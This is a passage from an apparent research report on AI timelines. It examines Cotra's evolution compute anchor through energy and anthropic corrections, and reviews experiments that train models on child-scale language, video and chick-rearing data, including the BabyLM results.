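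Ahuja and Schmidt assumed each simulation would run for 10^16 seconds, which adds 5 × 10^27 FLOP for Minecraft or 4 × 10^29 FLOP for the atmosphere. Either is less than a billionth of Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, but both figures assume that all 10^21 animals share a single world. Cotra allows only 10,000 FLOP per second for each worm's brain, so the surroundings would take more computation than the brains if simulating them took more than 10,000 FLOP per second per worm. Simulating a separate Minecraft world for every worm would bring the total to 5 × 10^48 FLOP.

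Nobody would do it that way, since a worm senses very little and neighbouring worms share the same soil. Shulman and Bostrom also think an artificial world designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably be a better place to evolve intelligence than a copy of nature, and would require less computation. But nobody has shown how simple such a world could be, so this correction could be anything from negligible to many orders of magnitude.

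The largest version simulates matter itself. *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines*, by a blogger called Meandering Moose, argues that neurons deserve no special place in the count. Within one lifetime, learning changes the brain, so it makes sense to count what the brain does. Across generations, selection changes DNA, and a neuron matters only through its effect on survival and reproduction, just like a heart or a gut. The post therefore counts atoms:

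Evolution's computation can be estimated by counting 1 FLOP per second for every atom in living things and their environment. This estimate uses 10^28 atoms per person and 10^10 people, then multiplies by 10^6 to include other life and the environment. Over 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^60 FLOP.

The post itself gives 10^70, probably by mistake. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that one FLOP per atom is far too low, because each atom's movement depends on the atoms around it. They also point out that the post doesn't explain the factor of a million.

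The argument about DNA is good, but it doesn't show that a simulation has to include atoms. If a neuron matters only through its effect on reproduction, so does an atom, and a simulation can leave out any detail that doesn't change which animals leave offspring.

### Limits from energy

Computation takes energy, so the energy that reached Earth limits how much evolution can have done. Ege Erdil used this approach, and he discusses the result in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. He starts from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information takes at least

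k × T × ln 2 joules,

where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of outer space, this is about 3 × 10^-23 joules. Earth receives and radiates about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, enough to erase 10^47 bits.

Erdil then lowers his figure for several reasons, which Ahuja and Schmidt list. One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures. Real systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times the minimum energy. Only a hundredth to a thousandth of Earth's energy goes into evolution, and Earth's surface is about 100 times as warm as 3 kelvin. These adjustments leave between 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil uses 10^36, which gives 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. This is his upper bound, and quoting it as Cotra's estimate overstates hers by a factor of 10,000.

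The energy limit also rules out evolution having performed 10^60 FLOP, because a billion years of Earth's energy could erase only 10^56 bits, even if all of it went to erasing them. A computer might still need 10^60 FLOP to simulate evolution atom by atom. The computation a process performs can be very different from the computation needed to simulate it, and many disagreements about this anchor come from confusing the two.

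Ahuja and Schmidt tried to lower Erdil's ceiling by assuming that the average joule reaching Earth produced no more computation than a joule used by a person. Their upper bound was about 2 × 10^40 FLOP when they counted the whole body's energy and 6 × 10^40 when they counted only the brain's. Their best guesses were much lower, at about 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37 respectively.

These bounds are hard to reproduce. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 100 watts. If their brain performs 10^15 FLOP a second, that is 10^13 FLOP per joule. Earth's energy over a billion years, 4 × 10^33 joules, would then yield 4 × 10^46 FLOP, about two million times the bound that Ahuja and Schmidt report. Their totals must depend mainly on further deductions, so their closeness to Cotra's 10^41 means little.

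### We only see the planet where it worked

Our own existence does not show that 10^41 FLOP would usually be enough to evolve human-level intelligence. Suppose evolution produces such intelligence on one planet in a thousand. Everyone who wonders how much computation it took lives on one of those planets, even though repeating the process with the same amount of computation would probably fail. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. It would occur even if the odds were one in 10^1000.

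The obvious correction is to divide the estimate by the chance of success. In the economist Robin Hanson's model of how civilisations spread, about one planet in 10^20 produces a civilisation that expands into space. Dividing by that chance would raise the estimate from 10^41 to 10^61.

This is too pessimistic. The AI researcher John Schulman points out that many separate runs achieve much less than one long run of the same total length. A new planet has to start again from nothing, while a longer run keeps what it has already found. Suppose that intelligence requires n "hard steps", each of which would take longer on average than a planet stays habitable. Shulman and Bostrom note that the chance of completing all of them in time t is proportional to t^n. With six hard steps, about Hanson's estimate, a run ten times as long is a million times as likely to succeed. Making success 10^20 times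 as likely then takes a run longer by a factor of

10^(20/6), or about 2,000.

The factor is about 5 million with three hard steps and about 50 with twelve, though the rule is only approximate once success becomes likely. Erdil combined Hanson's model with Schulman's point and concluded that the correction is at most about six orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's figure to 10^47.

#### Evidence from other clever animals

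Other species help to show how lucky our ancestors were. Observers will always find that every step needed for intelligence happened among their own ancestors, but they won't necessarily find the same steps in other lineages. If a trait evolved independently in several lineages (convergent evolution), it probably isn't extremely hard to evolve.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and resembled a small worm with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, also evolved to be clever, as did elephants. A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Evolution therefore seems to get from a simple nervous system to a clever animal fairly reliably.

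This evidence has gaps. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and the evolution of neurons may have required extraordinary luck. Octopus intelligence might work in a way that could never develop into ours, much as a chess program cannot become a general reasoner. No other species has reached human level, although Shulman and Bostrom observe that humans may have prevented this by occupying the niche first.

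#### Evidence from timing

The dates of past steps are informative too. Hanson imagines people who have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only from people who open all five. In one successful attempt he describes, the last three locks take 15, 17 and 19 minutes. The hardest of these three takes 100 times as long as the easiest on average, but among people who finish in time, all the hard locks take about equally long. The time left at the end also tends to be about as long as each hard lock took.

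Earth may stay habitable for about another billion years, so hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one can have occurred in the 6 million years since our line split from the chimpanzees'. Erdil adds that if the change from ape to human had been a hard step, such a short gap would imply about 100 hard steps in all, which does not fit the rest of the record. If most of what AI still lacks evolved in those last few million years, the correction for luck could be close to zero. The model is disputed, however, and *We Might Not Be So Strange* (Ball, 2025) reports research suggesting that the supposed hard steps were not so improbable, which would also shrink the correction.

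Some philosophers would dismiss the problem entirely. They hold that we should favour theories on which more observers like us exist, and such observers are far more common if intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom agree that this reasoning supports easy evolution, but warn that it can outweigh almost any contrary evidence, which many people will find hard to accept.

### Why engineers might need far less

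All the corrections for surroundings and luck raise the figure. The case for lowering it is at least as strong, because evolution was not a search for intelligence. Selection favours a cleverer animal only if the benefit outweighs the extra food its brain needs and the extra time it takes to mature, and in a very dangerous place the animal may die before it benefits from what it has learned. Much of selection acts on other things, such as the continuing contest between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that have always been lethal also keep recurring. Population sizes depend on how much food and space there is, and Cotra thinks they were probably much larger than an efficient search would need.

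Evolution also gets very little information from each life. Everything an animal does affects selection only through how many offspring it leaves, and much of that is luck. Even the generous example from Hledík and colleagues in the previous section allows only 600 bits per generation for a whole population.

Gradients, which most AI training relies on, are far more informative. Training uses six FLOP per parameter per token, about two to predict the token and the other four to calculate how a small change in each parameter would have altered the loss. A billion-parameter model therefore gets a billion separate corrections for about three times the computation of one prediction. Learning the same thing by changing one parameter at a time and checking the result would take a billion extra predictions. Evolution does better than that because it tests many genetic differences at once, but it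 has nothing like a gradient.

An important limit of this comparison is that gradients adjust the parameters of a network somebody has already designed, whereas evolution also had to find the design and the learning algorithm. Lin suspects that evolution searched a much larger range of designs than engineers had considered by 2020. If AI mainly lacks a better learning algorithm, gradients alone may not find it.

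Unlike evolution, engineers can reason about why something failed and copy what already works in brains, as they partly did with convolution. Byrnes expects people to design the key algorithm themselves, which would make the amount of computation evolution used irrelevant. Yudkowsky also thinks engineers' route is too different from evolution's for one to predict the other. According to *Bio Anchors*, a summary of Scott Alexander's writing on the subject, Yudkowsky thought that if one must use an anchor for training, it should be somewhere between evolution and a human childhood. A brain performing 10^15 FLOP a second for a billion seconds uses 10^24 FLOP, so this range spans 17 orders of magnitude. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn also considers evolution inefficient, and in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* he gives the evolution anchor less than half the weight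 Cotra does.

Existing systems support the case for a smaller figure. Training AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP, which by Cotra's estimate is what evolution used in about a hundredth of a second. She notes that at evolution's rate of progress, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the first animals with neurons, probably something like tiny jellyfish. Training GPT-4 would match about two seconds of evolution. But GPT-4 learned from text written by people, and AlphaStar began by learning from human games, so both drew on what evolution had already produced.

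Nobody knows how large the total saving is. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". A saving of 5 or 10 orders of magnitude would reduce Cotra's figure to 10^36 or 10^31 FLOP. A saving of 25 would reduce it to 10^16 FLOP, which is what one human brain does in ten seconds, so a saving that large makes sense only if the starting figure is much higher than hers.

### Starting the count later

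A forecaster can also get a far smaller number by starting later. Suppose the count begins when our ancestors split from the chimpanzees', 6 million years or about 1.9 × 10^14 seconds ago, and that 100,000 hominins were alive at any time, each with a brain performing 10^15 FLOP a second:

1.9 × 10^14 seconds × 10^5 hominins × 10^15 FLOP a second = 1.9 × 10^34 FLOP.

This is almost seven orders of magnitude below Cotra's figure. The later date accounts for about two of them, since 6 million years is a hundredth of 600 million. The other five come from counting only hominins, which together perform 10^20 FLOP per second, rather than all small animals on Earth, which together perform 10^25.

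That narrower count makes some sense, because most of the worms in Cotra's sum are not our ancestors. Nematodes and people last shared an ancestor more than half a billion years ago, and none of the changes that selection has made to nematodes since then have passed into the human genome. Those worms have affected us only as part of the environment, for example as parasites.

But the hominin version wrongly treats an ape's brain as given. The ape already had working vision, memory, movement and social learning, which had evolved over hundreds of millions of years. As the previous section explained, nearly all of the human brain's design must date from before the split. An engineer who could already build a machine that learns like an ape might reasonably use 2 × 10^34 as the computation needed for the remaining step, but for anyone else that figure omits most of the computation required.

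The figure of 10^15 FLOP a second is also very uncertain. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a range of 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 for one human brain. At the top of that range, the same 100,000 hominins would have performed 1.3 × 10^41 FLOP, slightly more than Cotra's total for all animals.

### An upper bound, an estimate or neither

| Total | What it measures | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^34 FLOP | Hominin brains since the split from chimpanzees | Neither, unless engineers can already build an ape-like learner |
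| 2 × 10^37 to 9 × 10^37 | Ahuja and Schmidt's best guesses from energy | Neither, because most of the deductions are uncertain |
| 10^41 | All animal brains, by Cotra's sum | A rough estimate of what brains did, probably on the low side |
| 10^45 | Earth's energy, by Erdil's deductions | A ceiling on what evolution computed, but not on the cost of simulating it |
| 10^47 | Cotra's sum with the largest correction for luck | A cautious upper bound for AI, if the simulated world is cheap |
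| 10^60 | Every relevant atom | Neither, because no one needs that much detail |

Cotra's figure is a poor estimate of what transformative AI will need, because engineers have so many ways to do better than evolution. It works better as an upper bound. Holden Karnofsky uses it this way on his blog Cold Takes, listing it among extreme milestones that may become affordable this century. But Cotra herself gave a 10% chance that the methods of 2020 would need more computation than this anchor predicts, and thought 25% would be defensible. A figure nearer 10^47 would be a safer upper bound, though forecasters who use it should say what kind of simulated world it assumes.

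The total is also easy to misuse in comparing people with machines. By the figures above, training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computation as a human brain performs in its first 32 years. If we add all 10^41 FLOP of evolution to one person's total, that total is five quadrillion times as much as GPT-4's training. But evolution did not run separately for each person. Dividing its computation among the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived gives 10^30 FLOP each, about 50,000 times GPT-4's training. That share still includes the evolution of other animals, such as worms, and the comparison counts none of evolution's computation toward GPT-4, even though people who evolved wrote its training text.

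## Training models on the data of a childhood

Researchers can find out how much a machine learns from a child's share of data by training a model on roughly what a child hears or sees and then testing it. Counts of words, images and FLOP cannot measure this. The remaining gap between the model and the child is an estimate of how much innate priors, the other senses, conversation, action and a better way of learning contribute together. No experiment so far separates these contributions, and each experiment leaves out part of the child's situation.

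### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is a yearly competition that began in 2023. Teams train a language model on at most 100 million words, an upper estimate of how many a child has heard by age twelve. A smaller track allows 10 million, which Frank's typical child hears in 18 months. Teams may choose their own text, but the organisers also supply a collection. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) reports that this collection includes 29 million words of conversation with children, 26 million from children's books, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from Wikipedia's simplified English edition. The rest is mostly adult conversation. About two fifths of the collection is written language, and even the speech is transcribed, so the model does not have to find words in a stream of sound.

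Many of the tests give the model two texts and check which one it assigns the higher probability. In BLiMP, the main grammar test, only one of the two sentences is grammatical, as with "the dogs near the gate bark" and "the dogs near the gate barks". EWoK tests everyday knowledge by pairing a plausible scenario with an implausible one. Guessing scores 50% on either test. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the 2026 tests, which also cover tracking objects as they move between boxes and whether human readers slow down at the words that are hard for a model to predict.

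The most successful method has been GPT-BERT, which Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel used to win both text tracks in 2024. It trains one network both to predict the next token, as GPT models do, and to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, as BERT models do. Charpentier and Samuel shifted the BERT-style predictions by one position to line up with the next-token predictions. According to *GPT or BERT* (2024), this requires no change to the network's architecture. A mix of one part next-token prediction to seven parts filling in hidden tokens worked well across many tasks.

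| Model | Words | Grammar (BLiMP) | World knowledge (EWoK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTG-BERT, the 2024 baseline | 100 million | 69.2% | 51.9% |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 | 10 million | 81.2% | 54.6% |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 | 100 million | 86.1% | 58.4% |
| GPT-BERT, 2025 baseline, ten passes | 10 million | 71.7% | 49.5% |
| GPT-BERT, 2025 baseline, ten passes | 100 million | 79.3% | 52.3% |
| Best scores reported from the 2026 leaderboard | 100 million | 80.75% | 59.5% |

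The 2025 figures come from *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). Different models achieved the two scores in the last row. The grammar score, from May, comes from *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), and the world-knowledge score comes from *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026).

GPT-BERT scored 86.1%, only 2.5 points below the human score. That is remarkable for a model trained on 100 million words, but it overstates the model's sample efficiency. In 2024, entrants could train a model on the same text any number of times, and one rival entry made 72 passes. Hu and colleagues found that entries trained with more computation scored higher. Charpentier and Samuel had also chosen training text that suited some of the tests.

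In 2025 the organisers limited models to ten passes over a full-sized corpus. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) distinguishes this limit on total exposure from the limit on the size of the corpus. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, accept that children may learn again from speech they remember, but consider hundreds of repetitions implausible. Even ten passes over 100 million words add up to a billion words, which would take almost 150 years to hear at the typical child's rate.

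Models in the competition use far less computation than a child has available, however. A GPT-BERT model with 120 million parameters that reads a billion words, or 1.3 billion tokens, uses about 10^18 FLOP. A brain performing 10^15 FLOP a second does that in about 16 minutes. Choshen and colleagues set no limit on computation, partly because they doubt that any entry exceeds what a child has available. BabyLM therefore measures what small networks can do with a child's amount of text, and larger ones might do better. Kim and colleagues estimated that with unlimited computation a model would need a fifth as much data, which suggests that more computation would help ordinary methods, but not enough to make up for trillions of missing tokens.

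Newer designs try to make better use of computation. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports 71.2% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words, almost the same as the GPT-BERT baseline, with 12 million parameters instead of 31 million. The recursive models in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* beat that baseline on every reported test at 100 million words. Models have also scored well on grammar tests in other languages. By May 2026, the best models trained on 50 million words of the language had scored 81.7% in Dutch and 78.6% in Chinese.

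### What the models fail to learn

World knowledge has improved much less than grammar. Hu and colleagues found that most 2024 entries scored near chance on EWoK. Some teams first reported scores of 60% to 70%, but the scoring program gave every tied pair the same answer. Most of the advantage disappeared when ties counted as guesses. The best score since then is below 60%.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the text may not contain the relevant knowledge, or that the networks learn grammar more easily than relationships between things. The first explanation is plausible for much of what EWoK tests, because a child holding a cup can see that it is smaller than the box it came in, so nobody needs to say it.

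Grammar tests of this kind also measure form more than understanding. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries scored about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The same entries fell short of Llama and of people on GLUE, a set of tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, even after further training for each task on up to 10,000 labelled examples. Models trained on 100 million words were also well behind children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, such as staying relevant.

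The organisers had hoped to replace that extra training with prompts, but in-context learning did not emerge reliably from so little text. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the circuits it needs develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. By Frank's estimate, a typical three-year-old has received about 27 million tokens, roughly 90 to 190 times fewer, and can already learn words from a few examples. This is one of the few cases where researchers can quantify the gap between children and models that remains after matching the data.

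However, the number may reflect standard pretraining more than neural networks themselves. In *Rapid word learning through meta in-context learning*, Wentao Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models repeated practice at learning a new word from a few sentences that use it. Models trained this way from scratch, on about as much child-directed speech as a child hears, learned new words about as well as a model pretrained on orders of magnitude more text. The practice covers only this one skill, but the result shows that changing the training method can remove a large part of a data gap.

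BabyLM's attempts to add sight and conversation have done less well. Teams could train on images with captions, or let a larger model correct their model's writing. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry with images beat the organisers' baselines, and no entry corrected by a larger model beat the best text-only entries. This is weak evidence against the value of either, since only three teams entered the image track in 2024 and one in 2025, and captioned photographs from the internet are a poor substitute for a parent naming the shoe a child is holding.

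### Models trained on individual children's homes

No single child hears BabyLM's mixture of books, subtitles and conversation. In *Baby Scale*, Feng and colleagues trained models on BabyView transcripts from 20 English-speaking families, separately and together. They used four tests. The first tested grammar with pairs of sentences, much as BLiMP does, but with a small vocabulary. The second compared word similarity in the models with people's judgments. The third checked whether a model applies the general properties of a category to a new member, such as an invented kind of animal. The fourth was EWoK. These are the results for the larger of their two GPT-2 models, averaged over five training runs.

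| Training text | Tokens | Grammar | Word similarity (correlation with people) | Inherited properties | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family, on average | 142,000 | 55.2% | 0.05 | 50.1% | 50.2% |
| The largest family | 725,600 | 58.1% | 0.04 | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| All 20 families | 2.84 million | 67.1% | 0.15 | 50.5% | 50.1% |

The models' grammar clearly improves with more data, even at this tiny scale. Their grasp of word meaning improves a little, and their knowledge of properties and the world hardly improves at all. GPT-BERT showed the same pattern. But the transcripts from all 20 families together amount to at most about five months of the speech directed to a typical child, so the table cannot show what a model would learn from a whole childhood of transcripts.

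Feng and colleagues extended the curves with up to 200 million words of invented conversations between children and carers, and all four scores rose steadily. However, GPT-4 wrote these conversations, and its knowledge of the world came from far more text than any child hears. The improvement shows that small networks can absorb such knowledge when the text spells it out, but not that the knowledge is available in ordinary family talk.

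Feng and colleagues also checked whether the words a model predicted well were those that children say early. The models' predictions explained the age at which children first say a word no better than a count of how often the word occurs.

In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (October 2026), Feng and Frank used a larger release of BabyView to measure how much it matters whose home the words come from. They trained 144 models, nine for each of 16 children, on 100,000 words apiece, then tested each model on new speech from every home. Models averaged 0.77 fewer bits per word on speech from the home they were trained on, which means they gave each word about 1.7 times the probability. This advantage appeared for all 16 children, and some of it remained in recordings made 6 to 12 months later.

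Most of the advantage came from vocabulary. Words missing from a model's training text made up 6% of the test but accounted for 95% of the difference. A program that only counts sequences of up to five words reproduced the pattern of similarity between homes, with a correlation of 0.91. The amount of grammar the models learned varied far less from home to home.

Feng and Frank then kept the total at 100,000 words but drew them from the homes of 1, 3, 10 or 18 children. Going from 1 child to 18 improved prediction of speech from all the homes by about 0.36 bits a word, but adding homes had no clear effect on grammar. A child who grows up in one home may therefore lose little grammatical information compared with a model trained on speech from many. The evidence was less clear with 250,000 words, so variety may help grammar somewhat.

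In the same study, the counting program predicted new speech from BabyView better than GPT-2 did until the training text reached 800,000 to 1.6 million words. When GPT-2's training was tuned, it overtook the counting program at 400,000 to 800,000 words. In 20 comparisons of several training settings, the original settings never worked best, while the strongest safeguards against memorising, combined with longer training, worked best 14 times. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' result for weight decay, and suggests that other studies with small amounts of data may understate what a network could learn from that data.

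All these models learn from text, without tone of voice, the sight of what a speaker is pointing at, or the chance to ask a question. The text does include the child's side of each conversation. When Feng and Frank removed the child's speech from the training text, prediction was worse by 0.26 bits a word than when they removed the same amount of speech at random.

### Why children's word learning speeds up

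Learners can reach the same final score but improve in different ways. Frank's August 2026 study compared the whole course of word learning in children and models. For the children, he used checklists on which parents marked the words their child could say. The 1,841 children were 8 to 36 months old, were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese, and had at least three checklists each.

His model treats learning a word as collecting evidence. For a given child and word,

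odds that the child says the word = a constant × age^κ.

The constant depends on how efficiently the child learns and how hard the word is. Every hour of speech counts equally if κ (kappa) is 1, and later hours count for more if it is larger. Frank's estimates of κ for the five sets of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3.

Suppose a child has a 10% chance of saying "spoon" at 18 months, or odds of 1 to 9. At 24 months the child is a third older. With κ at 1, the odds rise by a third and the chance becomes 13%. With κ at 10.6, the odds rise 21-fold and the chance becomes 70%.

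Frank compared this with GPT-2 models trained on transcripts of speech with children. He made 18 sets of text, from half a million to 24 million words, and trained ten models on each for 20 passes. He then measured how quickly each word became more predictable as the amount of text grew. The exponent of this relationship was close to 1, and each doubling of the data removed about a fifth of the loss that more data could still remove, however much text the model had already been trained on. Children's returns on the same scale increased with age.

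The two exponents measure somewhat different things. Parents report what a child says, which also depends on control of the tongue and willingness to talk, while a model's score depends on how well it predicts a word in context. Frank's formula also counts experience from birth. If useful word learning began at nine months, experience would grow by two thirds between 18 and 24 months instead of by one third, and the same improvement would imply an exponent of about 6. An exponent of 6 is still far above 1, so the difference between children and models is probably real.

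The cause of the acceleration is less clear. Children's memory and processing speed improve greatly in their first three years, whereas a network keeps the same size and learning rule throughout training. Children may also learn how to learn. For example, a child who knows "cup" and hears an unfamiliar word while looking at a cup and a whisk can guess that the word means the whisk. Frank doubts that simpler speech to younger children explains the acceleration, since parents seldom adjust their speech closely to a child's level and sorting text by difficulty has not helped models.

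If children learn faster as they get older because their brains mature, AI engineers may need a learner that changes as it trains. If the cause is instead learning to learn, in which children reuse what they know, the practice that Wang and colleagues gave their models may already supply part of what models lack.

### Learning to see from a child's video

*Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* showed in 2020 that a network could learn useful visual categories from SAYCam's head-camera video. Orhan and Lake (2023) extended this work in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, training newer networks separately on 194, 141 and 137 hours of video from the three children. Their best method gives a network two altered versions of one frame, for example cropped and recoloured, and trains it to represent both in the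 same way, without labels for what the frame contains.

The researchers then froze each network and tested what it had learned, mostly by training a single extra layer to name objects or places. They compared the results with those of the same kind of network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs. Averaged over nine tasks, the models trained on one child's video reached 65% to 70% of the ImageNet network's score, while a network with random connections reached 19%.

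These networks had no built-in idea of an object, a face or a place, so children could learn many of their visual categories from experience without one. The networks were weaker at separating an object from its background. Another set of models, trained to generate images, filled in the bottom half of a picture from the top half. They produced roughly the right colours and outlines but did poorly on details such as a dog's legs.

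Orhan and Lake estimate that matching a realistic childhood would take about a hundred times more video. The three children's recordings total about 40 days of waking life, so that would be about 11 years. More video would surely help, but it's hard to say how much. Combining all three children's recordings gave the network 2.4 times as much video as the first child's alone, but raised the average score only from 69.7% to 70.2%.

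Head-camera footage is also very repetitive. The first child's video supplied about 3.5 million frames, yet a network trained on a tenth of ImageNet, or about 130,000 photographs, did equally well. The child's viewpoint had no obvious advantage either, since 200 hours of short YouTube clips gave a slightly better score, 74.5%. But a child chooses where to look and what to pick up, while the network only receives the resulting video. The tests also gave the network many labelled examples, up to more than a million for ImageNet, which is far more than a parent provides.

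#### Connecting words with pictures

Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, added speech to the training data. They took 61 hours of SAYCam video from one child aged 6 to 25 months, about 1% of the child's waking time, and paired frames with transcripts of what people were saying. Their network learned to give a frame and a sentence similar internal descriptions if they matched and different ones if they didn't.

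In the test, the network had to match a word such as "ball" to one of four pictures from the child's world. It was correct 62% of the time, against 25% by chance. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 67%. When the researchers scrambled which sentences went with which frames, the network fell to about chance, so it must have learned from words and images occurring together.

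The network learned some links between words and objects without a built-in rule that new words name whole objects, or that each object has only one name. Psychologists have proposed that both rules are innate and help children learn words. But the test covered only 22 categories of visible objects, and accuracy fell to 35% on pictures of isolated objects from outside the child's recordings. The network was also trained on transcripts with the words already separated, and it processed the same data many times. It shows one way to learn words like "ball" and "car", but doesn't explain how children learn verbs, grammar or conversation.

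#### BabyView and models that predict video

BabyView offers sharper video from more children. In *The BabyView dataset*, Bria Long and colleagues (2024) trained standard networks on an early release of 493 hours and tested them on recognising objects, judging depth and dividing images into parts. Performance improved with more video but, even with the sharper video, stayed below that of networks trained on curated collections.

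Changing the training task may help more. In *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, Emin Orhan and colleagues (2024) trained networks to fill in hidden parts of SAYCam video clips, which required them to use motion. These networks recognised objects more robustly than networks trained on the same video as separate images.

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* describes a similar approach with BabyView. A model learns to predict how a scene will change, and researchers then use its predictions to work out depth, movement and which surfaces belong to one object. The model needs no further training for those tasks and can learn from a single child's video. Most children, however, can also reach into a scene and see what happens, which no recording allows.

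### Networks raised like chicks

Researchers have only a small sample of what a child saw, but they control everything that Justin Wood's chicks see in their boxes. For *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood built copies of these boxes in a video game engine. A simulated chick moved around in each copy and recorded what a real chick would have seen, which was a single object from a limited range of angles.

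The researchers trained vision transformers, a general-purpose type of image network, on 80,000 of these pictures from each box. The networks learned to represent pictures taken close together in time in similar ways, and could then recognise the object from new angles, as the real chicks had done. A chick that took in one new view every second would see 80,000 views in 22 hours, so on this task the networks did not need more data than the animals.

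This is the closest match between an animal's data and a machine's, but it is imperfect. The simulated chick wandered at random, while a real one follows the object it is attached to. The networks went through their pictures repeatedly. Researchers also used labelled pictures to train the final layer, which identified the object, whereas a chick shows what it recognises by walking towards it. Telling two objects apart is also a very limited skill compared with what children learn from sight.

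The learning rule also contains a prior. Treating successive views as the same thing builds in the assumption that the world changes smoothly. Wood's earlier experiments suggested that chicks make the same assumption. The network experiment therefore supports a very general prior over a detailed one.

### What success and failure can prove

If even one learner without a certain innate prior acquires a skill from no more data than a child gets, that prior is not necessary for the skill. GPT-BERT starts with no built-in knowledge of nouns, verbs or agreement rules, yet it scores close to people on BLiMP, a test of grammaticality judgments, after training on 100 million words. This is good evidence that detailed innate grammar is not necessary for such judgments, at least for a learner that can train on the same text many times.

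Children might still have the prior, because people can be born with things they could have learned. A model's success also counts only if its training data were no more informative than a child's and the test measures the same skill. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* argues that BabyLM's use in research on grammar depends on disputable assumptions about its text, training, models and tests. For example, a model trained on as many words as a twelve-year-old has heard gets too much data if the question is how a four-year-old learned to speak.

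A model's failure to learn grammar is much harder to interpret than success, because the learning method may be at fault. In 2024 LTG-BERT scored 69% on BLiMP when trained on 100 million words, while GPT-BERT scored 86% in the same competition. GPT-BERT's designers had changed the training method and the training text but had not given the model any rules of grammar, so LTG-BERT's lower score did not show that the remaining grammar must be innate.

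Models may also fail because their training data leaves out what they need to learn. Near-chance scores on EWoK could mean that people are born with some knowledge of the physical world, or only that family conversations leave out what everyone present can see. A network that watches 1% of a childhood and cannot touch anything lacks much of the experience from which a child could learn how objects behave. Much stronger evidence for innate priors would come from an experiment that nobody has run for a child. Many kinds of learner would have to fail when given a full childhood of sound, sight and touch and a body to act with, then succeed once researchers added the prior.

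## Which counting choices move AI forecasts most

Forecasters have had to work without such an experiment. Some use biological anchors to estimate how much computation is needed, then ask when a developer could afford it. Each order of magnitude in that estimate shifts the forecast by roughly one or two years. Others argue directly from the size of the data gap between humans and machines. Changing the gap by even several orders of magnitude may not change their conclusion, which usually depends on some other premise.

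### Cotra's six anchors

In her 2020 forecast, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods, and then when a developer could afford that much. She based the first estimate on six biological anchors. She gave each anchor a wide range of possible values and a weight, which is her probability that the anchor is the right guide.

| Anchor | What sets the amount of computation | Median FLOP | Weight |
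|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, with adjustments | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with one parameter per byte of the genome and feedback after years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
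| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. A summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one, but Cotra's own text has these two figures the other way round.

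The three neural network anchors together have 65% of the weight, so most of the forecast depends on this formula:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points.

Cotra assumes a model that performs 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience, ten times her estimate for the brain, and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters. The seconds per data point are the "effective horizon length", meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word finds out at once, while one that learns to run a company might have to wait years. With a typical short horizon of 32 seconds, her median of 10^31 FLOP implies about 3 × 10^13 data points:

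10^16 × 32 × 3 × 10^13 = about 10^31 FLOP.

Sample efficiency affects the forecast through the number of data points. A learner that needed a thousandth as many would need 10^28 FLOP, the median for the lifetime anchor, but only if it did no more computation on each one. If it replayed or imagined every experience a thousand times, the total would stay at 10^31.

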